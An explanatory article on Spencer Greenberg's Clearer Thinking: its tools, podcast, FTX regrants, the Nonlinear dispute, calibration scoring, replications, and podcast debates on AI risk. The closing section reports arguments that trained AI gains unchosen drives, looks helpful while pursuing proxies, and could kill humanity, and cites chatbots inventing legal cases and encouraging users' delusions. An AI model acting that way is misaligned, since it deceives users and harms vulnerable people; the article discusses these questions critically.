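# Clearer Thinking: Spencer Greenberg's organization, its podcast and the debate over AI risk

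## What is Clearer Thinking, and how is it tied to effective altruism?

Clearer Thinking is an organization that publishes free interactive tools for reasoning, making decisions and changing habits. It also runs Transparent Replications, which repeats recent psychology studies to see whether their results hold, and produces a podcast of long interviews. Spencer Greenberg, a mathematician and entrepreneur, founded the organization, is its chief executive and hosts the podcast.

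Many of the podcast's guests belong to the effective altruism or rationalist communities, which overlap. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to help others the most. The rationalist community is made up of people and groups around the forum LessWrong who study how to reason better, and many of them worry about AI. Greenberg has spoken at effective altruist conferences, given away money on behalf of an effective altruist fund and criticized the movement in print.

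### Purpose, structure and money

Greenberg explained his motives in The Browser's *Browser Interviews* series in about 2021. He argued that as technology grows more powerful, society must handle it more wisely or face far worse problems than it has now. His examples were nuclear weapons, which first made it possible for humanity to wipe itself out, and engineered viruses, which he expects biologists to be able to make much deadlier within twenty years. He had also noticed from a young age that his own mind jumped to false conclusions, and he wanted to help people with everyday errors such as the sunk cost fallacy (carrying on with something because of what one has already spent on it). Most of the tools address everyday errors like these. It is a separate question whether they also make society safer with dangerous technology, and Greenberg argued for that link only in general terms.

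The organization grew out of Spark Wave, Greenberg's company, which Clearer Thinking describes as a research lab and "startup foundry" that creates socially beneficial software companies. In a summary of its site meant for AI agents, Clearer Thinking calls itself a "not-for-profit organization" within the "Spark Wave ecosystem". That could describe several legal arrangements and doesn't necessarily mean it is a registered charity.

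Clearer Thinking has several sources of income. Its *Our Mission* gives grants and funding from Spark Wave as examples, without amounts. Supporters can pay $19.90 or more a month for perks, and the site sells coaching and specialized newsletters. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruist causes, commissioned an app from Clearer Thinking that trains people to match their confidence to how often they are right.

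Nearly everything else is free, for a reason that Clearer Thinking writes out as a formula:

impact = number of people reached × average value to each person

This reasoning implies that charging would shrink the audience by more than it could raise the value per person, which is plausible for a web quiz. If a fee drove away nine in ten users, those who stayed would each have to gain ten times as much to keep the total the same. But the formula leaves out the additional tools or better research that fees could fund, which could raise impact later. The paid coaching and memberships partly address this, and Clearer Thinking describes the policy as holding "as of right now".

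The site had over 50 tools at the time of the Browser interview and has about 80 today. The weekly newsletter goes to more than 400,000 subscribers. These figures measure reach, not how much the average reader gains. The organization says that it does not sell users' data but analyzes their answers in aggregate to improve the tools and to study its own research questions.

### The podcast

The podcast's first episodes came out in October 2020, and its 300th in February 2026. Clearer Thinking says that each week a guest brings four ideas to discuss in depth. Subjects include psychology, philosophy, economics, self-help and artificial intelligence. The website has full transcripts.

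Greenberg's own opinions can be hard to find in those transcripts because of how he interviews. In Clearer Thinking's *Our 100th episode!* (2022), Uri Bram, who works on the show, interviewed him about it. Greenberg guessed that he was at about the 78th percentile for agreeableness, the personality trait of wanting others to feel good, but also called himself "extremely skeptical" of what people tell him. When he doubts a claim, he rarely says so directly. He asks how the guest came to believe it, or begins "I would have thought that..." and gives a counter-argument for the guest to answer. He cares much more about giving listeners enough to judge for themselves than about telling them his own view.

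Listeners had complained in a survey that Greenberg did not challenge guests enough, and he said he was working on it. He also said that when a guest gets a checkable fact wrong, they pause, look it up and record the passage again. So if Greenberg doesn't challenge a claim on the show, that is weak evidence that he accepts it, and guests seem a little more accurate in the transcripts than they were in the original conversation.

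### Guests, a talk and a complaint

Early guests came from both communities. Anna Salamon co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. Arden Koehler and Rob Wiblin worked at 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist organization that advises people on how to do the most good with their careers. Elie Hassenfeld headed GiveWell, which looks for the charities that achieve the most per dollar. Before Hassenfeld's appearance, Bram had set out to provoke listeners in the podcast's tenth episode with a conversation about universities and GiveWell. The show offered GiveWell the chance to comment, and Greenberg and Bram both remembered its staff being very nice about it.

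Greenberg has also taken part in EA Global, the effective altruism movement's conference series. He recorded a podcast episode there in 2025, and years earlier he gave a talk at the San Francisco conference, *Intrinsic Values* (Greenberg, 2018). He said that people probably have several intrinsic values, meaning things they care about for their own sake. He also said that most people do not know all of theirs, and that finding out is worth the time.

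This position conflicts with utilitarianism, which many effective altruists lean towards. Utilitarianism holds that the right act is whichever produces the most well-being overall, and that only well-being has value in itself. Greenberg later developed his position into a philosophy of life, *Valuism*, which recommends working out what you intrinsically value and then using effective methods to create more of it. He thinks effective altruism follows from this for anyone who strongly values truth and the reduction of suffering, as most members of the movement do, while people with other values would reach different conclusions.

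In the third essay of the series, Greenberg and Ace describe people who put one important value, perhaps their most important, above everything else they care about. In Greenberg's experience, this often makes them unhappy, and it also produces less total value as measured by their own intrinsic values. He considers effective altruists "particularly prone" to this mistake.

The evidence here comes from personal acquaintance, and a convinced utilitarian could reply that she also cares about her friends and hobbies, but that those feelings should count for nothing against the suffering of strangers. Telling her that she does poorly by the sum of her own values will not persuade her if she thinks that sum is the wrong thing to maximize. The remark about unhappiness is harder for her to dismiss, because miserable people tend to give up and stop helping others.

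Greenberg has played a smaller part in collecting data on these groups. In *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, Berg (2024) thanks him, among others, for ideas and feedback on two surveys by the company AE Studio. About 375 people from effective altruism and alignment research answered the surveys. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend.

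### The Regrants program

The closest financial tie between Clearer Thinking and the movement was through FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried and a few others founded in 2019. Bankman-Fried had come to effective altruism as a student in 2012 through the philosopher Will MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours. The two discussed "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job to donate much of the pay. By the end of 2021, investors valued FTX at $40 billion, and Bankman-Fried was promising to give away nearly all of his fortune. The Future Fund, a branch of his foundation, concentrated on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. It distributed part of its money through regranting, in which a donor gives money to others who decide which projects receive it.

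Clearer Thinking became one of these intermediaries. It announced that it would make around 20 grants, each of at least $10,000 and "conceivably" as much as $500,000 (Clearer Thinking, 2022). Individuals, charities and for-profit startups could apply with any project aimed at improving the future. The first form took 20 minutes, and the deadline was 15 July 2022. Clearer Thinking received more than 630 proposals.

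While the team was judging the finalists, Clearer Thinking invited the public to help by offering $13,000 in prizes for a tournament on Manifold Markets, a site where users bet on future events. People could win by supplying arguments or evidence that changed the judges' minds about which projects to fund, or how generously, or by being among the 20 most accurate forecasters of the judges' final choices. The prize for changing minds paid directly for information about the projects. Forecasters instead needed to understand the judges' taste, and a project's merit mattered to their bets only so far as the judges could see it. The tournament announcement mentioned 28 finalists, while Clearer Thinking's later account has 37.

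That account, from November 2022, lists things the team learned from the applications. Two volcanologists, Mike Cassidy and Lara Mani, wanted to quantify the danger from very large eruptions. The philosopher Toby Ord has guessed that the chance of a supervolcano causing an existential catastrophe within a century is about 1 in 10,000, and the team was surprised by how little research supported such figures. A British security institute proposed to study past crises that nearly led to nuclear war and turn the lessons into a toolkit for officials. Another applicant was developing a test for vitamin B12 deficiency that would cost less than $5. The team had checked the project leaders' references and recommended some funding for every project it described.

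FTX collapsed the same week. Someone leaked a balance sheet from Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and FTX could not pay them. It filed for bankruptcy, and by MacAskill's account more than a million people could not get their money out. The Future Fund's staff resigned. Clearer Thinking added a note expressing dismay to its post. When a reader asked how many grants would still go ahead, it said it was looking into what had happened to each recipient.

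The volcanologists Cassidy and Mani commented under the Clearer Thinking post that, "like many others", they had not received their money before the collapse. They wrote that the funds were to come from the FTX foundation, which suggests that Clearer Thinking chose the winners and the foundation was supposed to pay them. Clearer Thinking did not say in that exchange how many of the other chosen projects had received their money in time. Cassidy and Mani thanked the team for a "great example of democratized funding" and asked whether anyone else could pay for the work.

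### Two explanations of the fraud

Greenberg then put a lot of effort into examining what had gone wrong. Clearer Thinking's *The FTX catastrophe* (2022) appeared within the month and ran for well over three hours, with five guests discussing the timeline, the warning signs and the effect on effective altruism. Greenberg had met Bankman-Fried a couple of times and had earlier interviewed him about cryptocurrency for the podcast.

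After a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in late 2023, Greenberg published a long essay on Bankman-Fried's character. He drew on the public record and on interviews with people who had known Bankman-Fried, to whom he had promised confidentiality. Greenberg asked whether Bankman-Fried believed in effective altruism and whether he has what Greenberg calls deficient affective experience, meaning little or no capacity to feel for others when they suffer, or little or no capacity to feel guilt. He considered three combinations: a sincere believer with ordinary feelings who was reckless and incompetent, a sincere believer without those feelings, and someone without those feelings who only pretended to believe.

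Greenberg summarized his conclusions for MacAskill in Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024). He thought Bankman-Fried very likely did believe in the movement's principles, or at least in utilitarianism, and that it was "reasonably likely" he had the emotional deficiency or something like it. Greenberg quoted Bankman-Fried's statement that "in a lot of ways, I don't really have a soul", and FTX's chief operating officer, who said Bankman-Fried had no empathy. In Greenberg's view, people with the deficiency can hold firm principles and fear punishment like anyone else, but they lack two of the things that keep most people from doing harm, and he does not treat that lack as wickedness.

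MacAskill would only say "maybe". He pointed out that depression, autism and medication for attention disorders can all make a person seem emotionally flat, and Bankman-Fried had reportedly had diagnoses of that sort. Greenberg replied that autistic and depressed people generally do feel empathy, even when others don't notice it. The essay's many reports that Bankman-Fried lied and manipulated people should only modestly raise the probability that he lacked empathy and guilt, because that trait is rare and plenty of people without it also lie and manipulate. His descriptions of his own inner life are better evidence, but they come without a clinical examination.

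The two men disagreed more sharply about the lesson. MacAskill had been an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund and had presented Bankman-Fried as a model of earning to give. He concluded that effective altruists should stop assuming they are more honest than other people, and that good governance is a better protection against fraud than good judgment of character. He relied on *Why They Do It*, a study of white-collar crime by Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School. Soltes found that fraudsters were often successful, admired people who drifted into crime without much calculation, in places where nobody checked them. It is easy to find out whether a company has a proper board, and MacAskill had heard that FTX had none. He would apply the same thinking to AI companies, where he cares more about oversight and incentives than about having sympathetic people in charge.

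Greenberg thought this gave too little weight to character. He proposed treating the two as factors in a product:

risk of fraud = character × incentive to commit it

Oversight reduces the incentive to commit fraud by raising the chance of getting caught. But a person with certain traits might be five or ten times as likely as others in the same position to commit a large fraud, and Greenberg believes that one can recognize some of these people better than chance. He admitted that he might be remembering his successes and forgetting his mistakes. MacAskill thought the five- or tenfold difference was probably right but doubted that anyone could measure the traits reliably, especially in people who have reason to hide them.

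If the risk is a product, halving either factor halves it, so what matters in practice is which factor an outsider can observe and change. That favors MacAskill's emphasis on governance, at least for institutions. His historical argument is weaker. He cited Bernard Madoff, once chairman of the Nasdaq exchange, as a respected figure whom no search for bad apples would have caught. Yet Soltes himself describes Madoff listening to his son's obituary over the telephone and then asking about interest rates. The fact that Madoff fooled the people around him doesn't show that his character was ordinary. An account that stresses governance is also more comfortable for anyone who misjudged Bankman-Fried in person, as MacAskill said he had.

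### The Nonlinear dispute

Between the collapse and that conversation, Greenberg took part in another dispute inside the two communities. It was about Nonlinear, a small organization that ran an incubator for new projects. Kat Woods and Emerson Spartz founded it in 2021, and both have been guests on Greenberg's podcast. Woods appeared in 2024 to talk about AI safety.

In September 2023 Ben Pace, who works for Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong, published the results of a long investigation into Nonlinear. *Sharing Information About Nonlinear* (Pace, 2023) sets out the allegations of two former workers, identified by pseudonyms. They described very low pay, isolation while they traveled and lived with the founders, financial dependence on Spartz and fear of retaliation if they spoke out. After talking to 10 to 15 people, Pace believed most of this, but he warned that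 much of his material came from a search for negative information and did not give a balanced picture. Nonlinear replied in December with a detailed rebuttal and an appendix of about 200 pages, calling the claims false or misleading. One of the workers had accused Nonlinear of refusing to put her pay in writing. Nonlinear said that it had a written contract with her and valued her package at about $70,000, most of it in travel, room and board.

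Greenberg's role mainly concerned procedure. He saw a nearly final draft the day before publication and found mistakes in it, including quotations from reviews of Spartz's former company that were not about Spartz. Pace corrected those. About two hours before the post was published, Greenberg also sent screenshots of messages relevant to one of the worst claims, that nobody in the house would fetch vegan food for a sick worker. The post went up with that passage unchanged, though it included Nonlinear's denial.

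Greenberg then objected publicly. Nonlinear had asked for one more week to assemble its evidence, and he could not understand why anyone would spend months on an investigation and refuse to wait that long. He argued that corrections never catch up with an accusation. He pointed to the rule at Transparent Replications, which gives a study's researchers at least a week to point out errors and then publishes their response, so they can correct the work but not stop it. In the same comment, he disclosed that he was friends with several of the people involved and had advised Nonlinear informally, without pay.

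Oliver Habryka, the head of Lightcone, defended the decision. He wrote that the former workers feared retaliation and would have been most exposed during a week when Nonlinear had the text and the public did not. Sources had also planned around a fixed date. Spartz had threatened to sue for libel if the post went out as it stood. Habryka took the threat as intimidation, while Spartz defended it as a response to falsehoods. Habryka said that the screenshots came too late and did not disprove the passage.

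After Nonlinear replied, Greenberg checked one of the disputed details himself. The parties disagreed about how hard it had been to get a taxi where the group had lived in Puerto Rico, so he phoned three companies there. Two did not answer, and the third quoted him $45 for a 40-minute ride. He called well over a year after the events, so this shows only that a taxi was available that day. Greenberg also got a partial concession from Habryka, who agreed that the post should have marked more of its statements as the workers' claims and said he now leaned slightly towards thinking it would have been better to wait. Habryka insisted that this did not excuse Nonlinear's threats.

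## How does Clearer Thinking train judgement, and does it work?

Most of Clearer Thinking's tools teach an idea or guide users through a decision, and it is hard to measure whether users think better afterwards. Calibration, the match between people's stated confidence and how often they are right, is easier to check. About 80% of the claims a well-calibrated person makes with 80% confidence are true, so calibration can be checked from a record of someone's answers. Calibrate Your Judgment, the app that Open Philanthropy commissioned, trains this skill.

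### Calibrate Your Judgment

Open Philanthropy wanted the app for its own staff, whose grants depend on guesses such as the chance that a political campaign will succeed. Luke Muehlhauser, who was in charge of improving forecasting there, argued in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* (2016) that people could get better at such guesses in a few hours. He wrote that without training, people might be right only 70% of the time when they feel 90% sure. He had also watched two beginners at a commercial webinar start out badly overconfident and finish with perfect calibration on the last set of questions.

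Greenberg's company Spark Wave started work on the app in mid-2016, and it came out in December 2018. It has thousands of questions on trivia, simple mathematics, politics and other subjects. Users answer, state how confident they are and immediately receive points. They can also see a calibration curve, which plots how often they were right against their stated confidence. A user who is right on only 65% of the answers she was "80%" sure of can see this and learn to say 65% when she feels that confident.

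A good forecaster needs more than good calibration. If half the statements on a list are true, a person who answers "true, 50% confident" every time is perfectly calibrated, but their answers don't help anyone tell which statements are true. The points therefore have to reward people for being confident on the questions they get right.

### Why the usual scoring rules confuse learners

Statisticians have long had proper scoring rules, which award points for probability estimates so that people get the best expected score by stating what they truly believe. While testing the app on users, Greenberg found that the points from the popular rules baffle beginners (*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, 2018).

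Under the quadratic rule, each possible answer contributes p × (2e − p) points, where p is the probability the user gave it and e is 1 for the true answer and 0 for the others. Suppose a user gives 60% to "true" and 40% to "false", and the statement is false. She gets 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64 points for the 40% she gave to the right answer and loses 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for the 60% she gave to the wrong one, so she gains 0.28 points even though she leaned the wrong way. A pure guess of 50% would have earned her 0.5 points.

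The logarithmic rule awards ln p for a right answer and ln(1 − p) for a wrong one, where p is now the user's confidence in the answer she chose. (Greenberg's paper prints the rule with the sign reversed.) Neither score can be above zero, so even a perfect player never gains points. A wrong answer loses the user 2.3 points at 90% confidence, 4.6 at 99% and infinitely many at 100%, so one mistake can outweigh everything else a beginner has done. Greenberg also suspected that a few such losses would frighten people away from reporting high confidence.

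His "Practical" rule repairs a proper rule in two steps. It subtracts the score that a random guess would have received, and then rescales the result so that a right answer at the highest permitted confidence earns a fixed maximum:

points = maximum × (score of the answer − score of a random guess) ÷ (best possible score − score of a random guess when right)

The app uses the logarithmic rule as its starting point, with a maximum of 10 points and a top confidence of 99%. A random guess on a true/false question has a probability of 0.5, which gives:

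- if right: 10 × (ln p − ln 0.5) ÷ (ln 0.99 − ln 0.5)
- if wrong: 10 × (ln(1 − p) − ln 0.5) ÷ (ln 0.99 − ln 0.5)

The last column of this table shows the average result for a user who really believes she has a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Points if right | Points if wrong | Expected points at a true belief of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | +2.7 | −3.3 | +0.9 |
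| 70% | +4.9 | −7.5 | +1.2 |
| 80% | +6.9 | −13.4 | +0.8 |
| 90% | +8.6 | −23.6 | −1.0 |
| 99% | +10.0 | −57.3 | −10.2 |

Right answers now gain points, wrong answers lose them, and a user who has no idea can say 50% and get zero. Users still score best on average by stating their true confidence, because the amount subtracted depends on whether the answer was right, not on the confidence they state, and the rescaling multiplies every score by the same positive number. The only exception is at the limits of the scale, where someone who is 99.9% sure has to say 99%.

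The losses under Greenberg's rule are finite but still large. One wrong answer given with 99% confidence cancels out nearly six perfect ones, so his worry about frightening beginners applies here too.

### Ranges are harder to score

The app also asks for prediction intervals, such as a range of years that the user is 90% sure contains the date of some event. A simple proper scoring rule deducts points for the width of the range, and deducts more if the true value lies outside it, in proportion to the distance. But a user who admits ignorance by giving a huge range loses a huge number of points. The rule also gives the same score whether the true value is at the edge of the range or in the middle.

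Greenberg's "Distance" rule fixes both problems. The score approaches 10 when a very narrow range is centered on the truth, falls towards zero when the truth is near an edge of the range or the range is extremely wide, and never drops below −57.3. To achieve this, he gave up properness, so users can sometimes score higher by misreporting what they believe.

Giving too wide a range can raise a user's expected score considerably. For example, a user might think an event happened between 1940 and 1960, with every date equally likely. Her honest 90% range is 1941 to 1959, which scores about 5.3 points on average with the app's settings. If she instead answers 1933 to 1967, she can expect about 6.6, although she is certain the event didn't happen before 1940 or after 1960. Beginners usually give ranges that are too narrow, so a push towards wider ones may help them at first, but it would mislead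 someone who was already well calibrated.

In *Reflections on the Development of "Calibrate Your Judgment"*, Muehlhauser (2018) expected many users to find the Calibrate Your Judgment app the most useful free calibration training available, but he also described its faults. Most of the trivia questions that Open Philanthropy had licensed were probably too easy or too hard for most users. Neither Open Philanthropy nor Spark Wave had made the project a priority, and it often stalled for weeks. He thought a better app would need many rounds of user testing, including large tests of which scoring rule teaches fastest. He also wanted a tutorial, questions on current events and forecasts of future events. The interval questions seemed to him the most engaging part of the app and perhaps the best for learning, but after the release Open Philanthropy removed hundreds of badly worded ones in response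 to complaints.

### Does calibration practice work?

When Clearer Thinking announced the app, Muir (2019) wrote that studies show this kind of training can quickly make predictions more accurate. Later research has been less encouraging.

*Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) is the most direct test of Greenberg's scoring. In two experiments, with 610 and 871 people, participants judged which of two urban areas had the larger population and said how confident they were. One group learned after each question whether they had been right. A second group also saw their Practical score each time and, after each block of questions, whether they had been over- or underconfident. A control group received no training. Neither kind of feedback improved calibration.

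A smaller study, *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023), had a better result. Over 11 weeks, 153 business students each made 52 forecasts about American college football. Less than half an hour of the more challenging version of the training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved accuracy. The students had practiced on general questions, so some of the skill seems to have carried over to real forecasts. The researchers described their training process as novel and did not present the study as a test of Calibrate Your Judgment. They compared students who were similar on measured characteristics, so unmeasured differences could still have affected the result, which they called a proof of concept.

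People whose calibration improves may also have learned only to be less confident. The webinar that had impressed Muehlhauser came from Hubbard Decision Research, a company that sells calibration courses. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested the company's three- to four-hour course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. Before the course, the analysts gave ranges that were too narrow, and afterwards they did better. But they had been underconfident on true/false questions, and became more so afterwards. Kelly and Mandel concluded that the analysts had become less confident in general, not better at sensing when they were right. The study had no untrained group for comparison.

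Muir advises beginners to take 5–15% off their initial confidence, which would have done the same to these analysts. This advice helps only people who are overconfident on the kind of question they are answering.

Martin and Mandel have the strongest evidence on the scoring itself, because their experiments were large and had a control group. But they used only one kind of question, and nobody seems to have run a trial of many hours with the app's varied questions. Teaching may matter more than scoring. In the study that Muehlhauser found especially compelling in 2016, which came from a series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments, an hour of instruction in probabilistic reasoning noticeably improved accuracy. Calibrate Your Judgment offers a great deal of practice, but it came out without the tutorial that Muehlhauser wanted.

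### A trial of the habit tool

Clearer Thinking has run a randomized trial of Daily Ritual, its free tool for forming habits. The trial, reported in *Does a simple tool cause people to create habits more reliably?* (Sadurska, 2022), recruited 404 people who wanted to start a new habit and assigned half of them to the tool. Daily Ritual took them through five exercises: listing the habit's benefits, putting up a reminder at home, writing to a friend who could support them, planning a smaller version for busy days and reflecting on what had worked for them before. The other half used a similar-looking program that only asked them to describe the habit concretely. For eight weeks, both groups reported how many days a week they had practised their habit.

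People who used the tool reported an average of 4.15 days a week, compared with 3.54 in the control group. The difference of 0.61 days is statistically significant but small by the usual convention, at about 0.28 standard deviations. Much of the difference came in the first week, when the gap was 1.35 days. The gap was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6 days in the following weeks, and 0.11 days in the eighth. Sadurska suggests repeating the program after six weeks.

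The similar-looking control program was a good choice because people who expect help may try harder or report more success. Sadurska also points out that the control group chose a specific habit and reported on it weekly, which few people do on their own, so the tool might look better compared with no program at all.

Missing data are a bigger concern. About 80 of the 404 participants do not appear in the main analysis, and a fifth of the rest missed at least one weekly report. Sadurska repeated the analysis with missing reports counted as zero days. The results table seems to have some columns swapped. If so, the gap shrinks to 0.28 days a week, which is still statistically significant but a modest gain of about one extra day of the habit every three or four weeks.

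### Transparent Replications

Clearer Thinking also checks other people's research through Transparent Replications, which takes its studies from five influential journals. Its *FAQ* lists these as *Nature*, *Science*, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, *Psychological Science* and the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. The project's budget limits it to studies it can run online with adults.

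The project picks papers by a fixed procedure so that the team can't single out results it distrusts. According to Transparent Replications' *Our Replication Process*, the procedure since August 2025 has been to take the newest suitable psychology paper from *Nature* or *Science* if one has appeared in the past four months. Otherwise, the team takes the newest suitable paper from one of the other three journals, in rotation. If a paper contains several studies, the team uses its judgement to choose one, preferring those that are central to the paper's claims and have unexpected findings.

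The team then tries to reproduce the published results from the original data. It rebuilds the study, asks the original researchers to check the materials and publicly registers its analysis plan before collecting new data. If the original design cannot test the paper's hypothesis, the team may evaluate the paper without rerunning the study, as Transparent Replications did with a 2023 paper on why people share misinformation.

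Each paper receives up to five stars on each of three scales. Transparency covers whether the data, materials and code are public and whether the researchers followed any plan they had registered. Replicability is the share of the main findings that appeared again, so a paper earns four stars if four of its five findings did. Clarity measures how likely readers are to understand correctly what the study found.

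Isaac Handley-Miner, who directs the project, reports in *What's the next frontier for improving psychological research?* (2026) that 12 of 15 studies had fully or mostly replicated by May 2026. He contrasts this with a large project published a month earlier, in which 49% of 58 psychology papers replicated. Psychologists whom his team surveyed had expected 55% of recent papers in top journals to replicate. Fifteen studies are too few to prove them wrong, since 12 out of 15 is compatible with a true rate from about 55% to 93%. Studies that can run online may also be easier to repeat than those that need a laboratory.

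*Three Surprises From Attempting To Replicate Recent Studies in Top Psychology Journals* summarizes Transparent Replications' first dozen reports. The papers averaged 4.1 stars for both transparency and replicability but only 3.1 for clarity. The team found no clear case of p-hacking, which means choosing among ways of collecting or analyzing data until a result looks statistically significant. It found minor cases of what Greenberg calls "importance hacking" in four of the twelve papers and more serious cases in three.

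In *Importance Hacking* (2022), Greenberg introduced the term for describing real but low-value results in a way that persuades reviewers to publish them. Researchers might show something in a simple video game and claim it holds in real life, or give a familiar idea a new name. They might stress that an effect is statistically significant when it is too small to matter, or leave out findings that spoil a neat story. Repeating the study does not expose this, because the result comes out the same. Greenberg compared p-hacking and importance hacking to two leaks in a pipe. If journals stop p-hacking but the pressure to publish stays the same, more researchers may turn to importance hacking.

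Many psychologists seem to share the concern. In a survey for Transparent Replications' *Is Tackling "Importance Hacking" the Next Frontier in Improving Psychology Research?*, respondents guessed on average that more than a quarter of recent papers in the top five journals were published because of importance hacking, and that only 41% were real contributions. They rated it a more severe problem than p-hacking. But only 210 people answered any of the main questions, though the team had emailed more than 2,500 psychologists and advertised the survey elsewhere. People unhappy with the field were probably more likely to reply. The star ratings have a similar weakness, because the people who look for importance hacking are the ones who named it, and whether a finding is trivial is more a matter of opinion than whether it failed to replicate.

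### The missing peer review

Some listeners have complained that neither Clearer Thinking's tools nor the studies behind them go through academic peer review. Greenberg responded in Clearer Thinking's *What listeners think Spencer's wrong about* (2025). He agreed that review blocks some very poor work and sometimes improves a paper, but said that it had improved his own papers only marginally and had taken a huge amount of time. He added that Transparent Replications keeps finding serious problems in papers that had passed review at the best journals.

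Clearer Thinking sometimes publishes in journals, usually when an academic collaborator handles writing and submitting the paper. To check new tools, it instead has about 40 randomly recruited Americans try each one and criticize it, then has a group of regular users do the same, and it receives more criticism after release. Greenberg conceded that he does not think every tool on the site is that useful.

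User testing of this kind is good for finding confusing instructions and dull exercises, but people can enjoy a tool without learning anything from it. The poor record of peer review also doesn't show that unreviewed work is just as good. The habit report has mistakes that a reviewer might well have caught. Besides the apparently swapped columns, it gives two different test statistics for the same comparison. It also treats a value of 0.1 as an increase of 0.1 days a week, when the value means that a model explains 10% of the variation between people. These mistakes don't overturn the main result, but Transparent Replications takes stars off other researchers' papers for similar errors.

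Listeners also asked whether the research relies too much on self-report. The habit trial does, since nobody observed whether participants exercised or meditated. People who had just written out the benefits of a habit and told a friend about it may have been more reluctant to admit skipping it.

### Finding out what one values

Another of Clearer Thinking's tools, the intrinsic values test, has to rely on self-report. It is meant to help people work out their intrinsic values, which is the first step of Valuism. One objection is that nothing can correct a user who gets this step wrong. A calibration curve will show a user that she is overconfident, but she gets no such feedback if she reports on a values test that she cares about truth for its own sake when she really wants others to think her honest. She may then pursue the wrong goal very effectively. A Valuist could reply that people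 who never examine their values make the same mistake more often. That is plausible, but showing that the test helps would require evidence about how people's lives go after they take it.

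## What have podcast guests argued about the danger of advanced AI?

Several podcast guests fear that advanced AI will pursue the wrong goals, as people do when they misjudge their own values, but with far worse consequences. Nate Soares makes the fullest argument in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group more than 20 years old, and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.

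Soares told Greenberg that it would be "a death sentence" to build superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at essentially every mental task, with anything like today's methods. People often think he means that the risk is tiny but worth attention, and he says they have misheard him. His argument has four steps:

1. Developers grow AI systems instead of crafting them, so nobody knows in detail how they work.
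2. Training gives the systems drives that nobody chose.
3. Small differences between those drives and what people wanted become large as the systems grow more capable.
4. A capable enough system uses the world's resources for its own ends, and humans die as a side effect.

The first two steps are about systems that already exist, so people can check them. The other two are predictions.

### Grown, not crafted

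Jim Rutt, a former chairman of the Santa Fe Institute, explained how language models work in Clearer Thinking's *Large language models, deep peace, and the meaning crisis* (2023). A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a neural network, which is essentially a huge collection of adjustable numbers. Software uses an enormous body of text to adjust the numbers until the network is good at predicting which words come next.

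The predictions are accurate on subjects the text covers at length, such as George Washington. On other subjects, the model produces something plausible. When Rutt asked GPT-3.5 for the ten most prominent guests on his own podcast, about five of the people it named had never appeared, though they were people he might well have invited. GPT-4 got nine or ten right.

Developers then train the model further. Greenberg described the main methods to Soares: people write examples of good answers, other people rate competing answers, and the developer gives the model standing instructions. Soares added that newer models also produce long chains of reasoning about problems such as mathematical puzzles, and that training reinforces the chains that end in a correct solution.

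Programmers write the code that trains a model but not the numbers that training produces, so they have no faulty line to delete when the model misbehaves. They can instruct the model or retrain it. Soares gave the example of Elon Musk's attempt to make the chatbot Grok less "woke", after which Grok called itself "MechaHitler".

Soares uses "drive" to mean whatever inside the network steers its output, and he tries not to treat the systems as people. He thinks invented court cases are one sign of such a drive. Chatbots have kept making up cases in legal briefs for years, even when users tell them to admit ignorance. Soares guesses that a brief full of fake cases looks much more like a lawyer's work than the words "I don't know" do, so the early training in imitation outweighs the later training in following instructions.

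Rutt would explain the same behavior without drives, as a statistical model filling gaps in its information. The word "drive" suggests that the tendency will persist in more capable systems, but the tendency shrank a lot between two versions on Rutt's question about podcast guests.

### Sugar and birth control

Soares defends the third step by comparing training with human evolution. Natural selection favored people who passed on their genes, and it gave them a taste for sugar and fat because that taste led them to the food they needed. Once people had the technology to make Oreos and Doritos, the same taste began to make them ill. An observer in the distant past would have seen healthy eaters, perhaps with a noticeable liking for honeycomb.

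Reproduction is another example. People invented birth control, and birth rates have fallen in rich countries. If people cared about passing on their genes above all, they would compete for places in sperm and egg banks as they do for places at universities.

The comparison with evolution shows that an optimizing process can produce minds that care about something other than what it selected for, but not how often this happens, since evolution is only one case. Nothing in evolution checked whether human drives were diverging from what was selected for, whereas developers can test a model and retrain it if they dislike what they see. Soares answers that more training usually replaces one set of odd drives with another.

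### Does better behavior show that training works?

Greenberg's main objection was that models have improved. He said GPT-5 is plainly under much better control than GPT-3 was, and asked twice why this trend shouldn't give people hope.

Soares replied that the same trend would appear whether developers are learning to make models care about the right things or the models care about odd things that happen to overlap with the right ones during training. A model trained to look helpful will look helpful in both cases, so he concluded that the improvement "is not evidence either way".

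A made-up calculation shows when this is correct. Evidence changes the odds between two theories according to how strongly each predicted it:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence on the first theory ÷ chance on the second)

Someone who starts at even odds between the two theories stays there if both made the improvement 90% likely. If the hopeful theory made it 90% likely and Soares's theory only 60%, the odds become 1.5 to 1 in favor of the hopeful theory, so belief in it rises from 50% to 60%.

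Soares is therefore right only if the two theories predict the improvement equally well, and they probably don't. Millions of people use these models for things their trainers didn't anticipate. A model that had learned only rough substitutes for helpfulness should go wrong more often in such cases, so the models' good behavior in them is some evidence for the hopeful theory, though not much.

Soares would rather look at the odd failures, where he thinks the theories diverge. His main example is chatbots that reinforce users' delusions. If someone asks a chatbot how to treat a person with signs of psychosis, it recommends sleep. But in conversations with such people, chatbots have sometimes encouraged them to think they are specially chosen, even though the developers were trying to prevent this.

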